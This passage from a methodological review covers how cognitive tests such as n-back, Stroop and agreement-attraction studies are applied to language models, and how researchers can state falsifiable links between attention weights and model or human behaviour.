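| High: Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | .81–.99 | .84–.93 | 2-back, even without a demonstration |

Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B did 1-back nearly perfectly, naming the previous letter throughout the sequence. Hu and Lewis also tried teaching it with short practice sequences and corrections, as an experimenter might teach a person, but after ten practice sequences it had still not got two in a row right. Because the model was doing a different task, its low 2-back score is almost no evidence about its memory.

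Gemma 2 27B started on the right task but drifted away from it. In 2-back, its answers began to fit 1-back better than 2-back about halfway through the 24 letters. In 3-back, they began to fit 2-back better than 3-back soon after the start.

Hu and Lewis suspected that the model was copying its own earlier mistakes, which stay in its input. To test this, they replaced its first few answers with ones that followed the 1-back rule, then let it continue. The more of these wrong answers it received, the more it kept following the 1-back rule. Correct answers had a much weaker effect.

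An average over the whole sequence hides this drift. A model that does 2-back well for twelve letters and then 1-back for the next twelve will get about half the letters right. So will a model that retrieves a wrong letter at random half the time, but only this second model has anything like a memory limit. Hu and Lewis think GPT-3.5 drifted too, but they show drift curves only for Gemma, and they put GPT-3.5 in the same tier because of its scores. Their explanation of the original result is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

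### What remains when the model understands the task

Misunderstanding is less of a problem for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back, first with a demonstration of only the level being tested, and then with graded examples, which fully demonstrate every level from 1-back up to that one.

| Task | Correct letter named | With graded examples | Correct "identical" or "different" | With graded examples |
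|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-back | 75.3% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| 9-back | 66.1% | 80.2% | 78.3% | 90.1% |
| 10-back | 57.1% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 84.8% |

The first two columns of results are more useful than the last two. Only 8 of the 24 letters are true matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 66.7% of the time. Llama's 71.9% at 10-back is barely better than that. Yet it named the correct letter more than half the time, far better than chance with 20 possible letters.

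From 1-back to 9-back, Llama gave the highest probability to answers that followed the instructed rule, with probability falling evenly for smaller and larger n. Hu and Lewis take this as a sign that it understood the task. The pattern also seems to fit a model that used the correct n but located the position imprecisely, so the decline at high n may well be a real retrieval problem. The graded examples still raised performance at 10-back by almost 15 percentage points, so better instruction could fix at least part of the decline.

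Gong's 2026 study gives the best evidence that performance declines even without drift. Gong identified the k-back rule that best fitted each of 15 models' answers at each of six values of n. This rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of the 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or above. Yet median d' fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back.

These results do not contradict those of Hu and Lewis, because Gong always showed the models correct answers to the earlier letters. The models therefore had no mistakes of their own to copy. This is a good way to study retrieval by itself, but it doesn't measure how often models drift when the input contains their own earlier answers.

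Gong's check can detect a model that does 3-back when it should do 4-back, but it would probably miss one that answers "match" to any letter it has seen recently. Such a model would get every true match right, and the instructed rule would still fit its answers best as long as true matches outnumbered the lures at any one wrong distance. In 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures one step away from the target and 4% of other non-matches, which is roughly what this simpler rule would produce. A d' well above zero may therefore partly reflect recognition of recent letters, with little memory for their order.

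### Construct validity and the labels on test groups

Even if a model understands a test, the test may not measure the ability it is named after. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Face validity means that the test looks like a reasonable measure of the construct, and content validity means that it covers all the construct's important parts. Predictive validity means that the score predicts later performance. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it correlates less with tests of different constructs.

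Studies of language models often rely on face validity alone. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momente, Suglia and colleagues (2025) used Gong and colleagues' n-back data as their only test of working memory. They found that n-back scores correlated more with models' scores on interactive word games than with their scores on standard benchmarks, and wrote that working memory seems to help with games. But with only one test per ability, they couldn't check whether working memory helped or something else n-back requires, such as following instructions over many turns. They acknowledge that current tests aren't guaranteed to measure the intended abilities in language models.

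Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tests into five groups by origin: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. Each group has two or three tests, so they could test the labels. The cognitive control group, for example, contains Stroop, flanker and go/no-go. If the groups correspond to real abilities of the models, a model's flanker and go/no-go scores should help predict its Stroop score beyond what its general ability predicts.

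They tested this by leaving out one model family at a time, such as Qwen, and using the others to build two predictors for each test. The first was a general factor computed from the other 12 tests. The second was the average of the other tests in the same group, after removing what the general factor explained. They then predicted the left-out family's scores, first with the general factor alone and then with both predictors.

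Adding the group reduced the typical error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so it may not have helped. Hou and colleagues ran the same analysis on all 600,600 ways to divide 13 tests into groups of these sizes. About 14.6% of these groupings did at least as well as the psychological one, so by the usual 5% standard, the psychological labels were not reliably better than arbitrary ones.

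A null result like this could just mean that the method is too weak to find anything. To check, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as in a human sample. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the true one, so the comparison with random groupings would probably have detected a structure of human strength. (The interval on the reduction in error was much less sensitive, and excluded zero in only 26 of the 100.)

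The general factor did much better. It accounted for 39% of the variation in scores across the tests and correlated at .80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. So models that did well on one test did well on others largely because they were bigger.

This analysis does not show that the psychological groups are equivalent to random ones, or that models lack cognitive control. The result may come from the text versions of the tests. In text, for instance, forward digit span is a copying task, so there is little reason to expect digit span to correlate with n-back. The two correlated at .08 in models, compared with .32 in people. But a direct comparison of how strongly the tests cluster in people and in models was inconclusive, because the interval was consistent with no difference.

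Even in people, it is doubtful that standard tests of "cognitive control" measure a single ability. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports that several research groups have found only weak correlations between these tests. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect strong correlations between them in models.

An explanation of test scores based on attention should be about a specific test. If a property of the attention heads tracks interference in the Stroop task, it is a candidate explanation of Stroop interference. To call it an explanation of cognitive control, researchers would also have to show that it tracks performance on the flanker and go/no-go tasks.

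### Demands of the prompt and the format

A test always requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements task demands, and they worry about them because a young child may fail a test only by misunderstanding the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt weak language models more than strong ones. (This is Jennifer Hu, not the Xiaoyang Hu of the n-back study.)

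Researchers gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more and a less demanding format. One problem was to tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from the ungrammatical "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding format, the model was given both sentences in a prompt and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was more grammatical. In the other format, the researchers didn't ask the model a question and only checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. For reasoning problems, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose between given answers.

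Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically reliable for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for a set of trick questions designed to invite a wrong intuitive answer. The team also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at different points in its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier in the less demanding format.

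These findings make correlations between attention and test scores harder to interpret. Suppose larger models have sharper attention heads and also score higher on a prompted test. The sharper heads might explain the higher scores, but larger models also cope better with the prompt, so their scores could be higher even if the ability being tested is the same. Scoring the same items by probability would help separate these explanations. If the correlation with attention then largely disappears, it was probably due to the demands of the prompt.

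A less demanding format isn't necessarily better. Hu and Frank note that answer options can introduce artefacts of their own. They cite another team's finding that models did better when writing an answer than when choosing one, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting. A result is therefore safest if it holds in both formats.

### Test items seen in training

A model may also do well because the test items were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Many psychological tests have been in print for decades, along with their answers. There is little evidence on how much contamination affects scores on cognitive batteries. Hou and colleagues say the models may have been trained on their published test materials, but they did not test for this. Several of their tests, including the false-belief stories, reuse the exact items from the human studies.

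Tests based on short stories are the most vulnerable to memorization, because a model can reproduce a remembered answer without working out what the characters believe. The n-back task is much less vulnerable, because a randomly generated sequence is almost certainly new. There are about 10³¹ possible sequences of 24 letters drawn from 20 consonants. A model could still be familiar with the instructions and the general pattern of answers, which might help it understand the task but wouldn't help it identify which letter came two steps back.

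Comparing conditions may reduce the problem of contamination. Some of Hu and Frank's materials were public before developers trained any of the models, but they argued that this mattered little because they were studying the difference between two formats and had no strong reason to think contamination would favour one. This argument holds only if contamination affects both formats equally. In their word-prediction task, a model that had memorised a passage might well give its last word a high probability when continuing the text, but do less well when prompted for the word. Memorisation would then widen the gap that Hu and Frank attributed to task demands.

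The most direct way to check for memorised answers is to test the model on new items with the same structure. One of the study's reasoning problems rewords the famous bat-and-ball puzzle: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must give the price of the coat. A model that solves the original but fails many such variants has probably memorised the answer. Success on the variants is less conclusive, since the model may have learned the puzzle's template.

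### Strong effects and unreliable differences

The last threat is statistical. Nearly everyone is slower on incongruent Stroop trials, so Stroop interference is one of the most dependable effects in psychology. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed why the size of a person's interference is still often not a good measure of that person's cognitive control.

An effect is reliable for an experimenter if it appears again in every new sample. For someone who studies differences between people, a measure is reliable if it ranks the same people in the same order each time:

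reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

If everyone shows nearly the same effect, an experiment will detect it easily, but people's scores will differ little, so the scores will have low reliability.

Hedge and colleagues gave students the same tests twice, about three weeks apart. Here are the reliabilities from their first two groups of students:

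| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker, response time on congruent trials | .74 | .69 |
| Flanker, extra time on incongruent trials | .40 | .57 |
| Stroop, extra time on incongruent trials | .60 | .66 |
| Go/no-go, presses on no-go trials | .76 | .76 |

In the first group's flanker results, the difference between incongruent and congruent response times was a more precise measure than congruent response times alone, with a typical measurement error of 15 milliseconds rather than 24. But subtraction also removed most of the variation between students. Ignoring changes between sessions, these figures imply that students differed by about 40 milliseconds (one standard deviation) in their congruent response times and by only about 12 in the difference.

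Low reliability also limits the correlations a researcher can find:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The flanker and Stroop tests had reliabilities of .40 and .60 in the first group, so even a perfect true correlation between them would show up as about .49. The observed correlation, with both groups combined, was .14, and correcting for unreliability raised it to only .25. Noise therefore explains only part of the poor agreement between these two tests of cognitive control.

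Better task design can fix this weakness. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes two tasks, a redesigned flanker task and one combining Stroop with a similar test, that each gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that unreliable measurement affects group comparisons as well as correlations, because it makes differences between groups look smaller. This matters when researchers compare models with people.

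A language model set to always give its most probable answer will normally give the same answers to the same prompts, so a simple retest would make almost any score look perfectly reliable. Comparing scores on two halves of a test, or on two versions of it, is more informative. Using such methods, Hou and colleagues found reliabilities of .87 or higher for 12 of their 13 tests, and .52 for the wagering test.

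Those figures are for overall scores, such as d' or average accuracy, across models of very different sizes. Reliability could be much lower for the difference in score between congruent and incongruent trials, or among a few models of similar size, where there is less variation to measure. Studies that link attention to interference often need these comparisons.

### A checklist before opening the model

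A researcher can work through these checks in order, since a failure at one of the early steps usually makes the later ones pointless.

1. Find out which task the model is doing. Compare its answers with those of nearby rules, such as 1-back and 3-back, and with simpler ones, such as answering "match" to any recent letter.
2. Plot performance over the course of the sequence. If it changes, rerun the test with correct earlier answers in the input to see whether the model was copying its own mistakes.
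3. Change the wording and the response format, and score the answers by probability as well as by what the model writes.
4. Generate new items. If the test uses published ones, compare the model's performance on the two sets.
5. Estimate the reliability of the exact number to be explained, using different items. If that number is a difference between conditions, the reliability of overall accuracy is no substitute.
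6. Give a second test of the same ability and at least one test of a different ability. If the two tests of the same ability don't go together, name the explanation after the test and drop the broader label.

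## Stating the link so that it can be proved wrong

Once a score has passed these checks, a researcher can ask whether attention explains it. The claim "Diffuse attention limits the model's working memory" is too vague to test, because a researcher who favors it can keep trying different heads and measurements until one fits. Even in the smallest GPT-2, about seven heads should correlate with any score at the usual 5% level by chance.

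A usable linking hypothesis settles six things before anyone looks at the results.

| What to state | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| The internal quantity | Entropy can stay the same while the weight moves from the target to a lure |
| The heads and positions | Some head will track the score by chance |
| The behaviour | Misses and false alarms may have different causes |
| The direction of the effect | Any difference at all counts as a success |
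| The rival explanation | The prediction may follow just as well from another account |
| The result that would count against it | Someone can explain away every failure afterwards |

Researchers who study how people read have the most practice at stating falsifiable links involving language models, and the problems that several of their links have had are informative.

### Surprisal as a link to reading time

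Shah and Varma divide a comparison between a model and people into three stages. The researcher adapts the task for the model, maps the model's output to a human measure (the linking hypothesis), and checks how well the two fit. For reading, the usual link is surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. The proposed link is that the time people take to read a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal. This specifies the quantity, the position, the behaviour, the direction and the shape of the relation. The claim would be weakened if people read two words of equal surprisal at reliably different speeds, after allowing for factors such as word length and frequency.

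Shah and Varma worry that such links are distal, meaning that a log probability is so different from a reading time that a good fit between them may not explain much. This is a fair concern about how much a link explains, but a test can still prove a distal link wrong.

### Queries as retrieval cues

People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both sentences need "was". Linguists call this agreement attraction, because the verb seems to agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject. I'll call that noun the distractor.

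A leading explanation is cue-based retrieval. Readers store each noun in memory with a few features. On reaching "were", they search for a noun that is plural, has the form of a subject and sits in the subject's position. No noun in either sentence has all three features:

| Noun | Plural | Subject form | Subject position | Cues matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| cabinets | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
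| cabinet | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |

English nouns look the same as subjects and as objects, so "cabinets" has the form of a subject. Readers therefore sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake, find that it is plural, and carry on as if the sentence were fine. They rarely make this mistake with "cabinet".

In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, Ryu and Lewis (2021) applied this theory to transformers. The query at "were" corresponds to the retrieval cues, and the earlier words correspond to the items in memory. The model learns the cues by predicting the next word, so no one has to write them by hand. For the sentence with "cabinets", the link predicts lower surprisal at "were", matching the faster reading. It also predicts higher attention entropy there, meaning that attention is more spread out, because two nouns now compete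 for it.

The entropy prediction has a weakness, because entropy ignores which position gets the weight. Suppose a head divides all its attention between the two nouns:

| Weight on "key" | Weight on "cabinets" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| .9 | .1 | 0.47 bits |
| .6 | .4 | 0.97 bits |
| .1 | .9 | 0.47 bits |

The last row is the clearest case of retrieving the wrong noun, yet its entropy is as low as the first row's. A researcher who expects this kind of error should measure the attention weight on the distractor rather than entropy.

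### Testing the whole pattern of agreement attraction

Most early tests used one model, usually GPT-2, and only sentences where people show the effect. The most thorough test so far, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026), compares the surprisal of 11 models with published reading times. Its sentences vary in whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the distractor has the same number as the subject, and whether the verb is correct. This gives four comparisons between a sentence with a potentially misleading distractor and one without. People show attraction in only one of them, when the subject is singular and the verb is wrongly plural, so a good link also has to predict no attraction in the other three.

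In sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed", all 11 models reproduced the human effect. The plural distractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 2.4 bits, making it roughly five times as probable (from about 1 in 6,800 to 1 in 1,300). Nine models also predicted a smaller effect for plural subjects with a wrongly singular verb. The human reading data don't show this second effect, though few experiments have tested for it.

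The results were much worse for relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where people show the same pattern as before. Eight models predicted the human effect, but ten predicted that a misleading distractor would speed up reading when the subject was plural and the verb correct, a case where the theory allows only a slowdown. None of the 11 models reproduced the whole human pattern, and results differed between model families. Testing only the first kind of sentence would have made the link look well supported.

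Even the models' successes may not come from a human-like retrieval process. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that people make agreement errors in writing, so the models may have learned the errors from their training texts. The surprisal effect also does not require self-attention. *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects* reports that LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries information forward from word to word, captured the critical human behaviour in three of six experiments.

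### Attention entropy in four languages

*Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* tested both surprisal and attention entropy. Syncretism means a word has the same form in different grammatical roles. In German, for example, the article "die" is the same for plural subjects and direct objects, while "den" shows that a plural noun is neither. Cue-based retrieval predicts more attraction when the form is ambiguous, because the distractor matches more of the verb's cues. People show this effect in English and German but apparently not in Turkish.

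The study measured how much surprisal and entropy changed at a wrongly plural verb when a plural distractor replaced a singular one. The stronger the attraction, the more surprisal should fall and entropy should rise.

| Language | Surprisal, syncretic | Surprisal, non-syncretic | Entropy, syncretic | Entropy, non-syncretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | +.095 | +.002 |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | +.007 | +.008 |
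| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | +.029 | −.010 |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | +.016 | +.017 |

The English results fit well. In German, surprisal fell by about the same amount for both kinds of sentence, so the models missed the effect of syncretism, although the paper's abstract also describes German as a replication. The Turkish models showed no effect of syncretism either, which matches people, but this is weak support because the estimates were too noisy to tell whether the models showed attraction at all.

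Russian is the hardest test. Some Russian nouns have a genitive singular that looks like the plural subject form, while their genitive plural looks different. With these nouns, people make more errors after the singular than after the plural, the reverse of ordinary attraction. The models did not reproduce this reversal. The plural distractor still lowered surprisal, by only 0.04, when it should have raised it.

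All the entropy changes were small, and only the English syncretic one was more than twice its standard error. The choice of heads may partly explain this. For each language, the study picked the layer in which the subject most often appeared among the five words the verb attended to most, then averaged all the heads in that layer. This rule is sensible because it doesn't depend on the result under test. But even in the best English layer, the subject was among those five words for only 63.1% of verbs, and averaging mixes heads that track subjects with heads that don't.

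### Stories that seem coherent

The same reasoning applies to whole stories. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies coherence illusions, in which an incoherent text seems coherent because something in it matches what comes next. The study tested ten models on Dutch stories from experiments with people. In one story, Megan eats one fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple.

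| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Again ate an apple" is | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | second lowest |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent, with a matching distractor | second highest |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | highest |

The illusion shows up in the third row, where the apple that Megan didn't eat makes the ending less surprising. This order held for 36 sets of four stories. For the two models checked against eye-tracking data, surprisal also predicted how long people looked at the critical words.

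A simpler explanation for most of this is that language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. The word "apple" appears twice before the ending in the first version, once in each of the next two and never in the last. Only the difference between the two middle versions requires the model to keep track of what Megan ate. In a parallel study with "too" instead of "again", the Dutch-only models gave those two versions similar surprisals, so repetition alone could explain most of the pattern there.

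Takmaz and colleagues also compared each head's attention entropy between the two incoherent versions. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the heads that differed were in the second half of the layers. The researchers ranked the heads by the size of the difference, regardless of direction, and noted that spread-out attention may reflect useful information gathering rather than confusion. This approach is reasonable for finding heads to study further, but no pattern of entropy could have counted against the link.

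They then blocked the output of the 25 top-ranked heads without changing their attention weights. The surprisal of "apple" changed in every version except the one with two pears, so these heads probably affect the prediction. But the spread of their attention stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether that spread matters.

### When the direction comes out wrong

Relative clauses give attention entropy its best result. People find "The firemen that the residents called attacked the house" harder than "The firemen that called the residents attacked the house". They slow down at "the residents" and again at "called". According to Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, Ryu and Lewis showed in a 2025 paper that GPT-2's surprisal doesn't differ at "called" but its attention entropy does. Dotlačil and Takmaz found the same in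 another kind of transformer, using 24 pairs of sentences:

| | At the start of "the residents" | At "called" |
|---|---|---|
| People | Slower in the harder sentence | Slower in the harder sentence |
| Surprisal | Higher, by about 6.5 bits | No difference |
| Attention entropy | No difference | Higher |

Surprisal predicts only one of the slowdowns, and entropy predicts only the other. This is good evidence that entropy adds information that surprisal lacks, and it shows that neither measure is enough on its own.

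The link did worse on ordinary text. Higher attention entropy should go with slower reading, and it did in one of three sets of reading times. In an eye-tracking dataset, people read faster where entropy was higher, for every choice of layers. In the third dataset, the direction depended on the layer. Since the hypothesis specified the direction, these results count against it, even though adding entropy improved the statistical fit.

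Entropy might fail partly because the softmax makes attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 give exactly the same weights, and therefore the same entropy, as scores of −7, −8 and −10, although in the second case nothing in the context matches the query well. Dotlačil and Takmaz propose a different quantity, energy, which takes the level of the scores into account. Energy from the fifth of the model's six processing steps predicted both slowdowns in the relative clauses and had the right sign in all three datasets, but energy from the sixth step had the wrong sign in two of them. A researcher who had not specified the step in advance could have reported either result.

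### Predicting people and explaining the model

All of these studies use quantities inside a model to predict what *people* do. If a quantity predicts human behavior, that is little evidence that it explains the model's own answers, and the reverse is also true. Attention entropy might track human reading times without affecting the model's next word, and a head might control the model's answer in a way unlike anything in human reading. Above a certain size, larger models predict the next word better, but their surprisal predicts human reading times worse.

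The four-language study took surprisal from GPT-2-style models and attention from BERT-style models, which can also use later words in the sentence. This is workable, if debatable, when both measures are stand-ins for human memory. But it can't show that attention causes the change in surprisal, because the two measures come from different networks.

For a claim about the model itself, the attention and the behaviour have to come from the same model on the same trials.

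### Attention inferred from choices

Some researchers use the word "attention" without looking at attention heads. In economics, it can mean how much weight a person gives to a feature such as price when making a choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) measured attention this way in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* because they consider interpreting token-level attention as human-like "tenuous".

They offered 12 language models a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. In the theory they tested, the value of a product is

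value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

and a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. To estimate these weights, the researchers varied the premium product's price and fitted an equation to the models' preferences. In simplified form:

preference for premium = a + b × log(price multiple) + c × treat + d × treat × log(price multiple)

Here "treat" is 1 for a treat and 0 for a practical purchase. The coefficient b is the effect of price on practical purchases and should be negative. c shifts the preference by the same amount at every price, while d measures how much the effect of price changes when the purchase is a treat. The theory predicts a positive d, meaning that price matters less for treats. A similar equation for quality should also have a positive d, meaning that quality matters more for treats.

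All 12 models chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so, which resembles human behavior. But only 26% of the combinations of model and framing changed both weights in the predicted direction, about as many as if each weight had moved up or down at random. This second result covers only ten models because the researchers couldn't get the necessary probabilities from the other two. The models generally responded sensibly to price and quality, but the framing didn't reliably change the weights as the theory says it changes people's.

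This method avoids having to decide which heads count, and its hypothesis can clearly fail. But a weight in a choice equation isn't a weight in an attention head. Many mechanisms could produce the same equation, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and a model without self-attention could have these weights too. Sun and colleagues also took the human pattern from a theory and earlier studies instead of giving people the same questions. Their conclusion that models and people choose by different mechanisms therefore depends on the theory being right about people.

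The estimates could still be useful as the behaviour to explain. A researcher might predict that the price weight falls whenever certain heads attend less to the price, and test this inside an open model.

### Two accounts of the same n-back error

The n-back task shows how to state a link between attention and the model's own answers. In the earlier 2-back example, the sequence is r, t, k, r and the target is t, so the model would be wrong to answer "match" at the final r.

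Gong compares two explanations. In the precision account, the head doesn't separate two back from three back sharply enough, so some of its attention lands on the lure, the r three back, and the model answers "match". In the interference account, the head attends to the correct letter, the t two back, but information about the other letters also reaches the final position, and the r three back causes the model to answer "match".

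Both accounts predict that errors will be concentrated on lures, so the errors can't distinguish between them. Attention averaged over all trials can't either. If the average peaks at the target with some weight on its neighbours, the model may be spreading its attention slightly on every trial, or it may be attending to the target on most trials and to a neighbour on the trials it gets wrong.

The accounts disagree more clearly about what should help. Consider a head whose scores depend only on position, and suppose the target's score is δ points above its neighbour's. Then

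weight on neighbour / weight on target = e^(−δ)

With a gap of 1 point, the neighbour gets 37% as much weight as the target. Sharpening with a temperature of 0.67 cuts this to about 22%. If misplaced attention causes the errors, that should raise d'. (If the gap is zero, sharpening does nothing, so a failure to improve doesn't rule out a head that is completely blind to position. Looking at where the attention falls would catch that case.)

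For the interference account, Gong writes sensitivity as a signal divided by noise. In slightly simpler notation:

d' = (S + β) / √(D² + Z²)

S is the separation that the target's own information creates between matches and non-matches. β is the average push from the other letters, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the noise from the other letters, and Z is all remaining noise. Removing half of the other letters' content halves both β and D. With invented values of S = 2, β = −0.5, D = 1 and Z = 1, this raises d' from 1.06 to 1.57.

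On this account, sharpening a few heads should do much less, because it can remove only the unwanted content that those heads add. A head that already gives the target 90% of its attention has only 10% left to correct, and the other heads and layers still add content from the wrong letters.

| | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention falls when the model errs | Off the target | On the target |
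| Whether the model's activations contain the information needed for the right answer | Missing or blurred | Present |
| What should raise d' more | Sharpening attention | Removing the content of the other letters |

Among the errors in the top row, misses, where the model answers "no match" to a true match, are a better test than errors on lure trials. On a lure trial, a head that selects for the current letter will attend to the lure, and this could happen under either account. On a miss, the target has both the right letter and the right position. If the letters are k, r, t, r, for example, selecting by letter and selecting by position both lead to the first r. Attention that lands elsewhere on a miss is therefore good evidence for the precision account.

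To check the middle row, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's activations. For n-back, the probe predicts whether the repeated letter was at the target or at a lure. This is the weakest of the three tests. One head could attend to the wrong place while other heads supply the right information, so a successful probe wouldn't refute the precision account by itself. It also wouldn't show that the model uses that information.

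The precision account can now fill in the form from the start of this section:

| What to state | Precision account of n-back errors |
|---|---|
| Internal quantity | Attention weight on the target, compared with the weight on the items just before and after it |
| Heads and positions | The heads with the largest effect on the answer, chosen by a separate test, with attention measured from the current letter |
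| Behaviour | Misses, and d' at each level of n |
| Direction | Less weight on the target goes with more misses, and sharpening raises d' |
| Rival explanation | Interference from the content of other letters |
| Result against it | On most misses, the target gets at least as much weight as either neighbour, and removing the other letters' content raises d' more than sharpening does |

The results may differ across levels of n. Attention might be on target for most misses at 2-back but off target at 4-back. Each account would then explain part of the decline. An average over the levels could hide this change, which is a reason to state the prediction for each level separately.

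## Measuring attention while the model takes the test

An open model can return its attention weights along with its answer, so the data are easy to collect, but their volume makes them difficult to work with. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, which produce about 640 million weights on a prompt of 500 tokens. A researcher has to reduce these to a few numbers, and the method used can create or hide a pattern.

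### Mean retrieval attention

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* tests the hypothesis that a model that does better on n-back should attend more to the letter it has to retrieve. For each trial, a sequence of 24 letters, Hu and Lewis computed each attention head's mean retrieval attention (MRAT), the average weight the head gives to the letter n steps back when the model names a letter.

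| Model | Correct letter named in 2-back | Highest MRAT of any head on any trial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | .09 | 38.95% |
| Qwen 2 72B | .81 | 71.98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .14 | 4.86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | 8.52% |

Within each family, the more accurate model has the higher maximum, but this pattern does not hold across families. Llama 3.1 70B is the most accurate of the four, yet its maximum is less than a quarter of that of Qwen 1.5 14B, which rarely names the right letter. The evidence within families is also weak, because it comes from only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair also differ in size.

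The Llama result puzzled Hu and Lewis. They pointed out that grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share keys and values, can't explain the difference because both families use it.

A maximum also tends to rise with the number of values. Qwen 2 72B has 3.2 times as many heads as Qwen 1.5 14B, so it has more chances of a high value. Hu and Lewis allowed for this by comparing how often high values occurred, after scaling for the number of heads. The larger model still had far more of them, so head count alone doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

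### Heads, layers and positions

A head can have a high MRAT without helping with the task. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites an earlier finding that some heads in BERT, a transformer from 2018, attend to a fixed distance regardless of the text. In Hu and Lewis's format, every exchange takes about the same number of tokens, so the letter two back is nearly always the same distance away. A head that always attends to that distance would have a high MRAT on 2-back by accident. This might be why Qwen 1.5 14B has a head that gives 39% of its attention to the letter two back, even though the model names the previous letter throughout. Running the same letters with 1-back instructions would be a good check. If the head's weight on the letter two back stays the same, the head isn't responding to the instructions.

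MRAT can also miss retrieval that does happen, because the input contains several copies of each letter. A model that receives r replies with something like "r and k are different", so the r appears in both the message and the reply. MRAT counts only the attention weight on the source letter. If Llama's heads read the letter from the reply, or from a nearby token that already carries information about it, their MRAT would be low even though they retrieve the right letter.

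Gong reduced this problem by adding up the weights on everything in the target's line: the letter, the answer shown after it and the line break. Even so, that analysis left out GPT-2 Large, because its most important heads did not attend to the target's line or the lines next to it.

A researcher also has to choose the position from which to measure attention. A transformer chooses each token at the position before it. When a model writes "k and r are different", the attention that can influence the choice of r is at "and", and attention measured at r comes too late. Hu and Lewis describe MRAT as the attention from each retrieved letter to its source, which could mean either position. In Gong's format the answer comes right after the current letter, so the current letter is the right place to measure.

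Gong selected heads by activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. The two runs used sequences that differed only in the target letter, so the correct answer flipped. A head ranked highly if its output from the first run restored much of the first answer in the second. Selecting heads by their attention pattern would be circular if the aim is to find out whether attention explains the answers, but this ranking ignores where a head attends, so the selection did not determine the attention pattern found in the chosen heads.

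A late layer's weight on the target's position only partly reflects attention to the target letter, because earlier layers mix letters together. Attention rollout tries to trace each letter through the layers. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes rollout as multiplying the tables of attention weights layer by layer, while accounting for what each position keeps of its own vector. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a related method, attention flow, agrees better than raw weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing the word. Both methods use only the weights and ignore what the heads pass on.

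### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens.

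The share of heads counted as having sinks depends heavily on the threshold. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues required a weight of 0.8 and used different prompts. They found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

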